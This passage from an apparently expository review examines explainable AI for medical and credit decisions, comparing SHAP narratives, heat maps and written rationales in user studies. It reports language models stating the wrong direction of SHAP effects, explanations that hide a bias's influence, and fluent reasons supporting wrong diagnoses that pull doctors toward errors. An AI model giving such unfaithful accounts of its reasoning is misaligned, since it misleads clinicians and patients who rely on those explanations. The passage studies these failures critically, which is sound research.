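Both charts add up to the right prediction. A second model that used only oxygen would make the same predictions for every real patient, but the first method would give that model's 20 points to oxygen. A doctor who sees no bar for oxygen should therefore not conclude that oxygen is medically irrelevant, because the model may be using the other input in its place.

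Treating the bars as causes is another mistake. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on German loan records from the 1970s. The model counted a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour, along with having no checking account. An applicant who took the bars as advice would close his account and damage his credit record. In a hospital, a treatment that doctors give only to the sickest patients could have a long bar pointing towards high risk even if it saves lives.

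### When a language model describes a SHAP chart

Developers often use a language model to turn SHAP values into prose. The language model usually receives the largest contributions, data about the person being assessed, averages for comparison, and instructions on length and style. The prose may misdescribe the SHAP values, which may themselves misdescribe the predictive model. Most tests check only whether the prose matches the SHAP values. For example, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) defines faithfulness as agreement with the SHAP values and assumes that these are faithful to the predictive model.

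The German loan records make it easy to separate faithfulness, correctness and plausibility. Suppose an applicant has a critical credit history, and this lowered his predicted risk. A language model could write:

- "Your critical credit history counted in your favour." This is faithful and states his record correctly, but most readers would find it implausible.
- "Your critical credit history counted against you." This is plausible and states his record correctly, but it is unfaithful because the direction is wrong.
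- "Your spotless credit history counted in your favour." This is plausible and has the direction right, but it is false about the applicant.

Language models often make the error in the second sentence. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five of them explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each explanation covered the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The share of inputs whose direction the text stated correctly was:

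| Language model | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% |

With three inputs per explanation, GPT-4o mini made nearly one such error per text on average. All five models were better at repeating the input values, getting at least 92.9% correct.

In 86% of the errors, the text presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements *plausible falsehoods*. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. When all three inputs favoured a student, two of the models described strengths as risks and wrote of past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. Experts would probably find such errors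 hard to spot, because the false statements match what they already expect.

Automatic checking can remove many of the errors in written explanations. He and Martens generated 100 explanations from five datasets, including diabetes and stroke, and chose the worst of four runs as their starting point. The text stated the direction correctly for 95.8% of inputs and the value correctly for 99.0%, but about 30 of the 100 explanations contained at least one error. Errors in the order of importance were the most common. A second step extracted each claim and compared it with the SHAP table, and a language model then revised the faulty texts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 6 and then to 3. When the researchers added a step to make the prose flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

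### When a model writes its own reasons

Other systems write an explanation without a SHAP chart. The one that Kayser and colleagues built first predicts a finding, then generates a sentence word by word. At each step, it calculates:

probability of the next word, given the X-ray, the predicted finding and the words so far

The system makes its prediction before it writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the prediction. The predicted finding is also one of the inputs to the explanation, so the system will write reasons for whichever finding it predicted, such as pneumonia or a haemorrhage. In one case it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and radiologists still rated the explanation highly for correctness. If a model instead writes its reasons before answering, they can influence the answer, but the model may still reach it in some other way.

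In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) developed a test of whether a model's explanation matches what affected its answer. A second language model changes one idea in a question, such as a patient's age, while keeping the question realistic. The test repeats this for each idea to estimate which ones affect the answer, then compares them with the ones the explanation implies were important. If changing a patient's sex changes the diagnosis but the explanation mentions only her symptoms, the explanation is unfaithful. In a task on social bias, Matton found explanations that hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

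The 2026 results for LLaVA-RAD point to a similar risk with images. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested heat maps, not written explanations, but the model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the X-ray. Its answers can therefore rarely depend on a shadow in the image. If it explained an answer by citing a "dense shadow at the base of the right lung", the explanation would probably be unfaithful even if the shadow was there.

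As Fok and Weld argued, such a sentence could still help a doctor who checks it against the X-ray. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP chart might not help, since its values would add up whether the prediction was right or wrong. Tests without users cannot show which explanation leads to better decisions. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, true statements supporting a wrong diagnosis misled doctors into accepting it.

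## Experiments with heat maps and written explanations for medical images

Medical images allow a direct comparison between heat maps and text, because software can either colour an X-ray or describe it in words. Two experiments have compared these formats with medically trained users. Several others have compared marks on an image with a prediction alone.

### Four displays for chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 participants, mostly from Britain and Romania, ranging from medical students to radiologists in training. After taking a screening quiz on three X-rays, each participant judged 80 chest X-rays online, 20 with each display: the prediction alone, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

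The same model made all the predictions, but the researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI system, so that a bad experience with one would not affect their opinion of the next. The model was right on 70% of the X-rays, according to the majority view of three experienced radiologists, so participants saw about six wrong suggestions with each display. Participants who scored in the top 20% earned double pay.

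To analyse the answers, the researchers used a statistical model of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = AI correctness + format + (format × AI correctness) + (format × explanation correctness) + (format × explanation correctness × AI correctness) + participant + X-ray

The multiplied terms let a format help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong. The last two terms account for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between X-rays.

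When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. In 100 X-rays with 30 wrong suggestions, the 6.2-point drop means about two extra errors. Text users made up for most of this by accepting more of the correct advice, so overall accuracy was similar with all four displays.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with written explanations and 63.8% on average with the other displays. If 63.8% is close to the average for the two displays with heat maps, text raised agreement with wrong advice by about 7 points and agreement with correct advice by only about 2. On this rough calculation, text made participants both more likely to agree with the AI overall and worse at telling good advice from bad.

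The evidence is weaker than it may look from these numbers. The differences between text and the other displays were significant at the 5% level before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but some of the study's effects were no longer significant afterward. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the direction of the result fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which crowd workers also over-relied more on words than on a picture.

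### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

When the AI was wrong, the three radiologists rated an explanation's correctness by how well it identified signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation that accurately described a shadow that looks like pneumonia could therefore score highly even if the patient did not have pneumonia.

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gives four combinations:

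| | Higher-rated explanation | Lower-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | *Convincing*: good reasons for a correct finding | *Confusing*: poor reasons for a correct finding |
| AI wrong | *Misleading*: good reasons for an incorrect finding | *Revealing*: poor reasons for an incorrect finding |

Convincing and revealing explanations steer the user towards the right decision. With text alone, participants' accuracy on these cases was an estimated 76.5% in the statistical model. With both text and a heat map, accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. It was also higher than with the prediction alone, although the paper gives this gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another. The benefit of the combination remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

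Compared with no explanation, confusing and misleading explanations reduced accuracy by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with heat maps and text together, though the second result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). With text alone, accuracy depended less on the quality of the explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with a heat map, because they were more willing to accept a poor explanation when it was written.

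The same tendency is dangerous when the AI is wrong. Participants who saw a misleading text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. Fok and Weld predicted this problem for models that are wrong for a credible reason. Making the sentences more accurate will not remove the problem, and may make some wrong diagnoses harder to reject.

The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad explanations to the X-rays, so the misleading explanations may have accompanied harder images. A doctor could misread an X-ray that looks like pneumonia even without the AI. The comparison with no explanation largely addresses this problem because it uses X-rays from the same half of the ratings. The match is imperfect, since the researchers sorted the control images by their average rating across formats. Only 24 of the 80 X-rays had wrong advice, and misleading explanations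 accompanied only some of those, so a few images could have influenced the result.

Bad heat maps seem to help users notice the AI's mistakes in a way that bad text does not. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful. They presumably saw colour in an irrelevant place and took it as a sign of a mistake. Kayser and colleagues did not find this pattern for text alone or for text combined with a heat map.

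The combination made participants more sensitive to the quality of the explanation, which helps only if quality is a good guide to whether the AI is right. Given the gains and losses above, the combination would improve average accuracy over a bare prediction if explanation quality matched the correctness of the advice in more than 38% to 48% of cases, depending on which figure for the gain is right. In ordinary use the match should be fairly common, because correct predictions tend to have better explanations. Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays with a wide spread of explanation quality, so their sample does not show how often each pairing of explanation quality and correctness would occur in a hospital.

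These results support Mayer's prediction that text works better beside the relevant part of a picture than alone. But the combined display also contains more information than either the text or the picture, so the extra information, rather than the arrangement, may have caused the benefit.

### Preference and reading time

Participants ranked the displays after using all four. The researchers also timed each decision, leaving out the 5.1% that took more than two minutes.

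| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Share ranking it first | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 |
| Heat map and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 |

Text had the best average rank, although slightly more participants ranked the combination of text and heat maps first. Heat maps alone came last, behind the prediction with no explanation. Participants also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the system with text, although the two systems were identical. A hospital that chose a display based on its doctors' preferences could easily end up with text alone, which performed worst when the AI was wrong.

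Showing a heat map and text together added about seven seconds to each decision compared with showing the prediction alone, or about 12 minutes over 100 X-rays. A hospital that already displayed text would lose almost no time by adding a heat map, since the difference of 0.3 seconds was not significant. Participants spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, so any mistakes they noticed in the text did not slow them down.

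### Four formats for skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation formats among 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students and 623 lay people. *Nature Medicine* published a later version on 4 August 2026. The more detailed figures below come from the 2025 preprint. Its main results for lay people match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's summary of the journal article.

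Each participant saw 12 photographs of skin, each with a diagnosis predicted by a model. The prediction came with the model's confidence alone, a heat map, three similar images with that same diagnosis, or text from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

Lay people had to decide whether a mole was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The physicians and students had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses, with a menu of 445 skin diseases to help them complete each entry. The AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases for lay people and in about 79% of cases for physicians.

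Another model made the diagnoses. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the image and that model's prediction, whether right or wrong, and asked it for the reasons in short bullet points. The text therefore supported the prediction even when it was wrong, as it did in the system that Kayser and colleagues built. Xu and colleagues also instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident. Their results apply to one style of writing, whereas Spitzer and colleagues varied the structure of the text in a trial with radiologists.

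Half the experimental conditions asked for a diagnosis before the AI's advice appeared. This table shows the change from that first diagnosis to the second one, in percentage points:

| Format | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first-listed diagnosis correct | Physicians, correct diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
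| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The physicians' columns cover cases in which the AI was right and cases in which it was wrong.

Text explanations affected lay people's accuracy the most. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant on its own after statistical adjustment, but the overall pattern was (p = 0.032). On the unadjusted figures, text would give higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Text improved average accuracy in this experiment because the AI was right 83% of the time.

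GPT-4V's explanations seldom described signs of disease that were absent, and more often cited criteria that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI had mistaken a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Such moles can be irregular without being cancerous, so a lay reader could see that the sentence matched the photograph and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Misleading explanations had much the same effect on the doctors and students who read the chest X-rays.

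### Did physicians do best without an explanation?

News accounts of the research highlight a contrast between lay people and doctors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction and were "not tripped up" by incorrect assistance, but both claims are less certain than they sound.

The physicians' first-listed diagnosis improved most with the bare prediction, by 8.1 points more than with text, but the difference was not statistically significant (Xu and colleagues give p = 0.268 in the main text and p = 0.205 in a supplementary table). The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of text, so the experiment does not rule out a large disadvantage or a small advantage for text.

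The ranking also depends on the scoring method. When an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in the top three, heat maps produced the largest gain, at 48.8 points, followed by the AI's prediction without an explanation. Text explanations came last on both measures, so it is a reasonable guess that they helped these physicians least. There is no good evidence that the physicians were better off without any explanation.

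The sample was small for so many comparisons. With four formats and two orders of presentation, the 153 physicians fell into eight groups averaging 19 people. Individual differences in knowledge of skin disease could easily produce gaps of several points between groups of that size.

The one apparent benefit of written explanations for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 (p = 0.018 for the difference). This could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, even if the explanations do little to improve the diagnosis itself.

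### Were the physicians resilient to wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any explanation format. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. In Zewe's article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

However, the physicians' diagnosis was usually wrong before they saw any advice. Their first-listed diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and their top three included the correct one in 16.1%. They had only a single photograph and no medical history, and several of the conditions were hard to recognise, so these low scores do not mean that they were bad doctors. Physicians who were already wrong could not become less accurate by switching to a different wrong diagnosis.

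This is a *floor effect*, in which a score that is already low cannot fall much further. Lay people started at 69.7% and lost up to 21.1 points after wrong advice, but the physicians could not have lost that much even if they had followed all of the wrong advice.

There were also far too few useful cases to show whether text, heat maps or similar images are safer when the AI is wrong. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions and, at 11.5% accuracy, would start with a correct answer in about 0.3 of these cases. A group of 19 would then have only five or six correct answers that a wrong prediction could lead them to change, and possibly fewer, since images that the AI gets wrong may also be difficult for people.

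The physicians also often rejected correct advice. After seeing the AI's prediction, their first-listed diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, and the correct answer was in their top three in about 60%. If they had copied the AI, they would have been right about 79% of the time. Some of their apparent resilience may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow the system, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

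Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to medical students to try to rule out task difficulty as an explanation. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). Participants who knew more about skin disease also tended to be less deferential.

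This measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right in 11.5% of cases. The physician has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of being wrong in both of two cases where the AI is wrong, and the researchers would then probably label the physician as deferential. For a lay person with 69.7% accuracy, the chance is only 9%. Students who knew less dermatology would look more deferential than physicians even if both groups gave the AI's advice the same weight. For the same reason, it is not surprising that participants labeled deferential were less accurate before they saw the advice.

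A better test would record how often each physician adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whether or not their original answer was correct. Expertise could still plausibly protect doctors, since someone who knows the signs of a disease can use that knowledge to check an explanation. But the experiment by Kayser and colleagues is stronger evidence about trained users who receive wrong advice. Participants judged one finding at a time, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion always counted as an error, and written explanations increased those errors.

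### Advice before or after the first diagnosis

In the other half of the conditions in the skin experiment, participants saw the AI's advice from the start. They made a diagnosis with the advice on the screen, then reconsidered it after the advice disappeared. This kept the number of decisions the same in both orders.

By the second decision, the order made no detectable difference to accuracy. Physicians who had diagnosed first were 2.0 points less accurate (p = 0.572), while lay people who had done so were 0.5 points more accurate (p = 0.650).

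The share of fully deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the text appeared before they made their own diagnosis than when it appeared after. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' defences against AI errors. This comparison is fairer than the one between physicians and students because random assignment should have given the groups similar skill on average.

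However, a 19-point increase in a group of average size is only about four physicians, and the supplement to the preprint reports no significant difference in deference between the two orders among physicians. The increase also started from an unusually low level. The share of deferential physicians when text was shown after the first diagnosis was the lowest in the raw results and the second-lowest in one adjusted analysis, so some of the increase could be due to chance variation in that starting point.

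Asking doctors to diagnose first is still a sensible precaution. It keeps a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's output, and psychologists have long known that an initial suggestion can influence later judgments. But it takes extra time, and these results do not show that it leads to better final diagnoses.

### Does a heat map add anything to a prediction?

Some experiments have found clear benefits from marking the image. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heat maps with factory workers inspecting electronic products and radiologists looking for lung lesions. Both control groups saw the AI's score without a heat map. The maps improved *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on normal and abnormal cases, by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists.

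The workers and the radiologists both search an image for a small abnormality, a task for which Larkin and Simon's theory favours a picture. Once the heat map shows where to look, the user can check the answer by eye. The workers may have gained more than the radiologists because a scratch on a circuit board is easier to confirm than a shadow in a lung, which needs more interpretation.

Other results for chest X-rays are mixed. Kayser and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. In one, by Susanne Gaube and others, visual explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in the task. In the other, by Jennifer Tang and others, maps of the location of lung nodules did not improve performance. Senoner and colleagues did find a benefit for lung lesions, so the type of abnormality alone cannot explain when heat maps work. The map's accuracy, the AI's quality and the doctors' skill may all matter.

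*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasons. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI predictions to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Each dermatologist used plain AI in one phase and explanations in another, so practice may account for some of the improvement if the explanations always came second.

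An earlier study of similar explanations, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that they made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system than AI without explanations did. Xu and colleagues cite it as a comparison in which accuracy did not differ significantly. A doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to seek a second opinion when one is needed.

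### Whether heat maps expose a biased model

Supporters often argue that heat maps reveal when a model uses the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

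Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to also see heat maps. For the biased models, these maps marked parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned an attentive clinician.

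Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, which was not a significant difference (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may have helped a little, but they did not come close to protecting clinicians from the bias.

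This seems to conflict with Kayser and colleagues' finding that a poor heat map can help users reject wrong advice. One possible reason is practice. Their participants saw 40 heat maps, half of them with text, and many of the maps were obviously poor. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw only a few biased predictions, and about two-thirds did not know beforehand that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who is not expecting a mistake may see a patch of colour over bone as a technical quirk. The two experiments also measured different things, and a heat map can help users reject some errors without much effect on average accuracy.

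### Marked regions or example images

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two other ways to support a chest X-ray diagnosis. Its 220 participants included 132 radiologists, whom Kayser and colleagues had left out, and the rest were doctors in internal or emergency medicine. A *local* explanation marked the relevant part of the patient's X-ray. A *global* explanation showed a typical example of the suggested finding from another patient, which the doctor could compare with the current image.

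When the AI was right, the doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%. Doctors also spent less time considering the advice with local explanations. Marking the region made correct advice easier to accept, perhaps because the doctor did not have to work out which features of another patient's X-ray were relevant.

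The format of the explanation had a small effect compared with the advice itself. With either format, doctors reached the right answer in only about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong. Some of their errors may have been due to difficult X-rays rather than the AI's advice. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that medical training alone protects users, and neither a marked region nor an example image reliably helped them recognise a wrong diagnosis.

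## Experiments on how written explanations are structured

The written explanations in the chest X-ray and skin experiments each argued for a single diagnosis. A language model could instead compare several diagnoses, or go through its argument step by step. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared these structures in a randomised trial with radiologists. Other researchers have tested sentence templates, rules, advice split by data source, and diagrams, mostly on students and other lay people.

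### A short answer, a list or step-by-step reasoning

The trial's 101 American radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. They typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a menu. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three outputs from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI:

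- The *short answer* gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The *ranked list* gave the five most likely diagnoses, with a brief comment on each.
- The *step-by-step reasoning* gave one diagnosis and went through the evidence for it.

GPT-4 wrote a separate answer for each format, so the radiologists received different content as well as a different structure. For example, one patient was a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye. The eye was painful and had been blind for years, and she had a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver. The step-by-step text named the diagnosis in its opening lines and then linked it to her blindness, the mass and the spread to other organs. The short answer mentioned melanoma as a possible source of her cancer. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not mention melanoma.

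| | Radiologists | Average length of output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

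Radiologists who read the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the short answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who read the list (p = 0.004). Neither the short answer nor the list clearly improved accuracy compared with no AI. The three groups found the AI's help about equally useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in accuracy. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups.

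The groups were small, and 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part did not finish. If a long text led less committed radiologists to quit, those who remained in that group may have been better than average.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning lets physicians judge whether the model is right, so that they follow good advice and override bad advice. To test this, they sorted the cases by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and counted how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, they compared the radiologists' diagnosis with the first item.

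| GPT-4's output | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases if they read the reasoning, 30.6% if they read the short answer, and 80.0% if they read the list. The short answer had 63 words and hardly any argument, yet radiologists who read it rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read 189 words of reasoning. This weakens the support that the gap between the reasoning and the list gives to the researchers' account. The list may have made errors harder to reject, but there is no sign that the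 reasoning made them easier to reject.

Another result counts against the idea that radiologists were checking the argument. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, a careful reader should have become more doubtful. Compared with cases where the explanation was right, agreement was 9 points lower among radiologists given the short answer and 13 points lower among those given the list, but slightly higher among those who read the reasoning. This last group benefited because the diagnosis was correct, but they do not seem to have noticed the faulty reasons or been put off by them.

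The figures fit a simpler interpretation, that the reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. Compared with the short answer, it reduced under-reliance but did not change over-reliance. That is still better than Kayser and colleagues' result, in which written explanations made doctors and students more likely to accept wrong advice.

These results rest on few cases. GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis for four of the 20 patients, which gives 92 decisions by 23 people. The first item of the list was wrong for seven patients, so the columns of the table describe different sets of cases. Some wrong answers are also easier to reach without advice than others. A radiologist who recognised that the woman's cancer had spread, but not where it started, could have written "metastatic carcinoma" without the list. The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before they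 saw the advice, so their agreement with it does not show that it influenced them.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did badly because five named options look like a complete set. They cite 1970s research in which people using fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, overlooked causes that the diagram left out. This is plausible, since the list omitted the right diagnosis for four patients. But the list also had a more basic weakness, because its first item was wrong more often than the other outputs.

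### Better text or better answers?

GPT-4's diagnosis was right for 16 patients when it gave step-by-step reasoning, 15 when it gave the short answer, and 13 when it gave the list, counting only the first item. Asking a language model to reason before it answers can improve the answer, so the radiologists may have done better simply because they received better advice.

By a rough calculation, the list's lower accuracy could explain most or all of its disadvantage. If the first item of the list had also been right for 16 patients, there would have been three more correct suggestions. Radiologists in this group followed 75% to 88% of correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, at most 20% to 37% of them could have been right, because the rest agreed with it. Each extra correct suggestion would therefore have raised accuracy on that case by between 38 and 88 percentage points. Three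 such cases out of 20 would have raised average accuracy by 6 to 13 points, and the actual gap between the list and the reasoning was 9.7 points.

The short answer was wrong in only one more case than the reasoning was. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.3 to 4.5 points, which leaves part of the 7.2-point gap unexplained.

The researchers tried to separate the two causes in several ways, including an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer (p = 0.016) and 2.8 times as high as with the list (p < 0.001). This is the trial's best evidence that the text itself mattered. However, unless otherwise stated, Spitzer and colleagues count a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in it. If they did so here, the adjustment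 treated the list as correct in three cases where its first item was wrong, and the comparison is still unfair to the list.

The researchers also repeated the comparison using only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, which had no significant advantage. They note that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight patients, and they are so high that GPT-4 was probably right about all eight. This analysis therefore cannot show whether any format helps users catch errors, but it suggests that radiologists do about as well with a list as with reasoning when the advice is equally good.

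Two other adjustments are harder to interpret. After the researchers adjusted for experience, computer skills and other differences between the radiologists, reasoning's advantage over no AI rose to 15.1 points (p < 0.001). It is unclear whether reasoning still beat the short answer, because the paper gives the same 7.0-point difference (p = 0.081) for two different comparisons. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of both the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, reasoning's advantage shrank to 4.6 points over no AI (p = 0.012) and 2.5 points over the short answer. The list became 4.8 points worse than no AI (p = 0.005). But the format largely determined the length of the output, so a statistical adjustment can hardly separate their effects. Reading time may also be part of how an explanation works, in which case adjusting for it removes some of the benefit.

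When radiologists with a subspecialty read cases from their own field, the long reasoning text improved their accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI (p = 0.003), about the same as for the whole sample. This gives no sign of an expertise reversal effect, in which detail that helps novices burdens experts. However, the trial had no novices for comparison, and the cases were hard enough that many specialists may still have needed the detail.

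A hospital that used this early 2024 version of GPT-4 would have good reason to ask it for step-by-step reasoning, whether the benefit came from the text or from the better diagnoses. The difference may not carry over to newer models. The researchers expect the accuracy gap between prompting methods to narrow as models improve.

### Arguments that rule out other diagnoses

Doctors often reach a diagnosis by eliminating the alternatives, so they might prefer an explanation that does the same. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians at two German epilepsy departments to rate three kinds of argument. The physicians had a lot of experience with seizures and very little with AI. They read ten reports on real patients who had briefly lost consciousness from an epileptic seizure,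 fainting or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like an epileptic one but has a psychological cause.

The software filled in sentence templates with facts about each patient. For a hypothetical patient with epilepsy, the three kinds of argument might read:

- *Attribution*: "Because she bit her tongue and was confused afterwards, an epileptic seizure is most likely."
- *Counterfactual*: "If she had turned pale and recovered at once, fainting would be most likely."
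- *Exclusion*: "Because she did not turn pale and recovered slowly, fainting can probably be ruled out."

The counterfactual and exclusion arguments each had a second sentence about the other alternative, in this case a psychogenic seizure.

The physicians rated attribution best overall and found it the easiest to understand and the most plausible. But before seeing the software's explanations, they had written their own, and one of their most common approaches was to rule out other diagnoses. When they did this, they often also noted that the case was typical of the diagnosis. They gave all three templates low scores when asked whether they would explain the case to a colleague in a similar way.

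The follow-up interviews suggest that this was because the physicians disliked seeing the same kinds of argument for every patient, however simple or ambiguous the case, and had no information about how reliable the predictions were. Two facts are also little evidence for ruling out a disease in this field, where doctors usually have to combine many weak clues to reach a diagnosis. The low ratings for exclusion may therefore reflect poor examples of it rather than a dislike of the approach.

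The explanations were not entirely faithful either. The software chose the facts for the attribution template using LIME, which makes small changes to the inputs and records which changes affect the prediction most. If LIME picked a fact that medical experts had not linked to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced it with a less influential fact that the experts had linked to it. This would make an explanation more plausible but hide cases in which the model was relying on something odd.

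The study measured opinions, not reliance. In eight of the ten cases, all the physicians chose the correct diagnosis themselves, and they were generally confident, so the explanations could add little. The study does not show whether arguments by exclusion would help a less certain doctor reject bad advice.

### Prose and rules in early expert systems

Researchers were comparing ways to word explanations long before language models existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with if-then rules, and developers made them explain each conclusion by showing the rules they had used to reach it. A medical system might display "IF fever AND shadow on X-ray THEN suspect pneumonia", or put the same rule into ordinary prose. A language model's written reasons, by contrast, may not describe what produced its answer.

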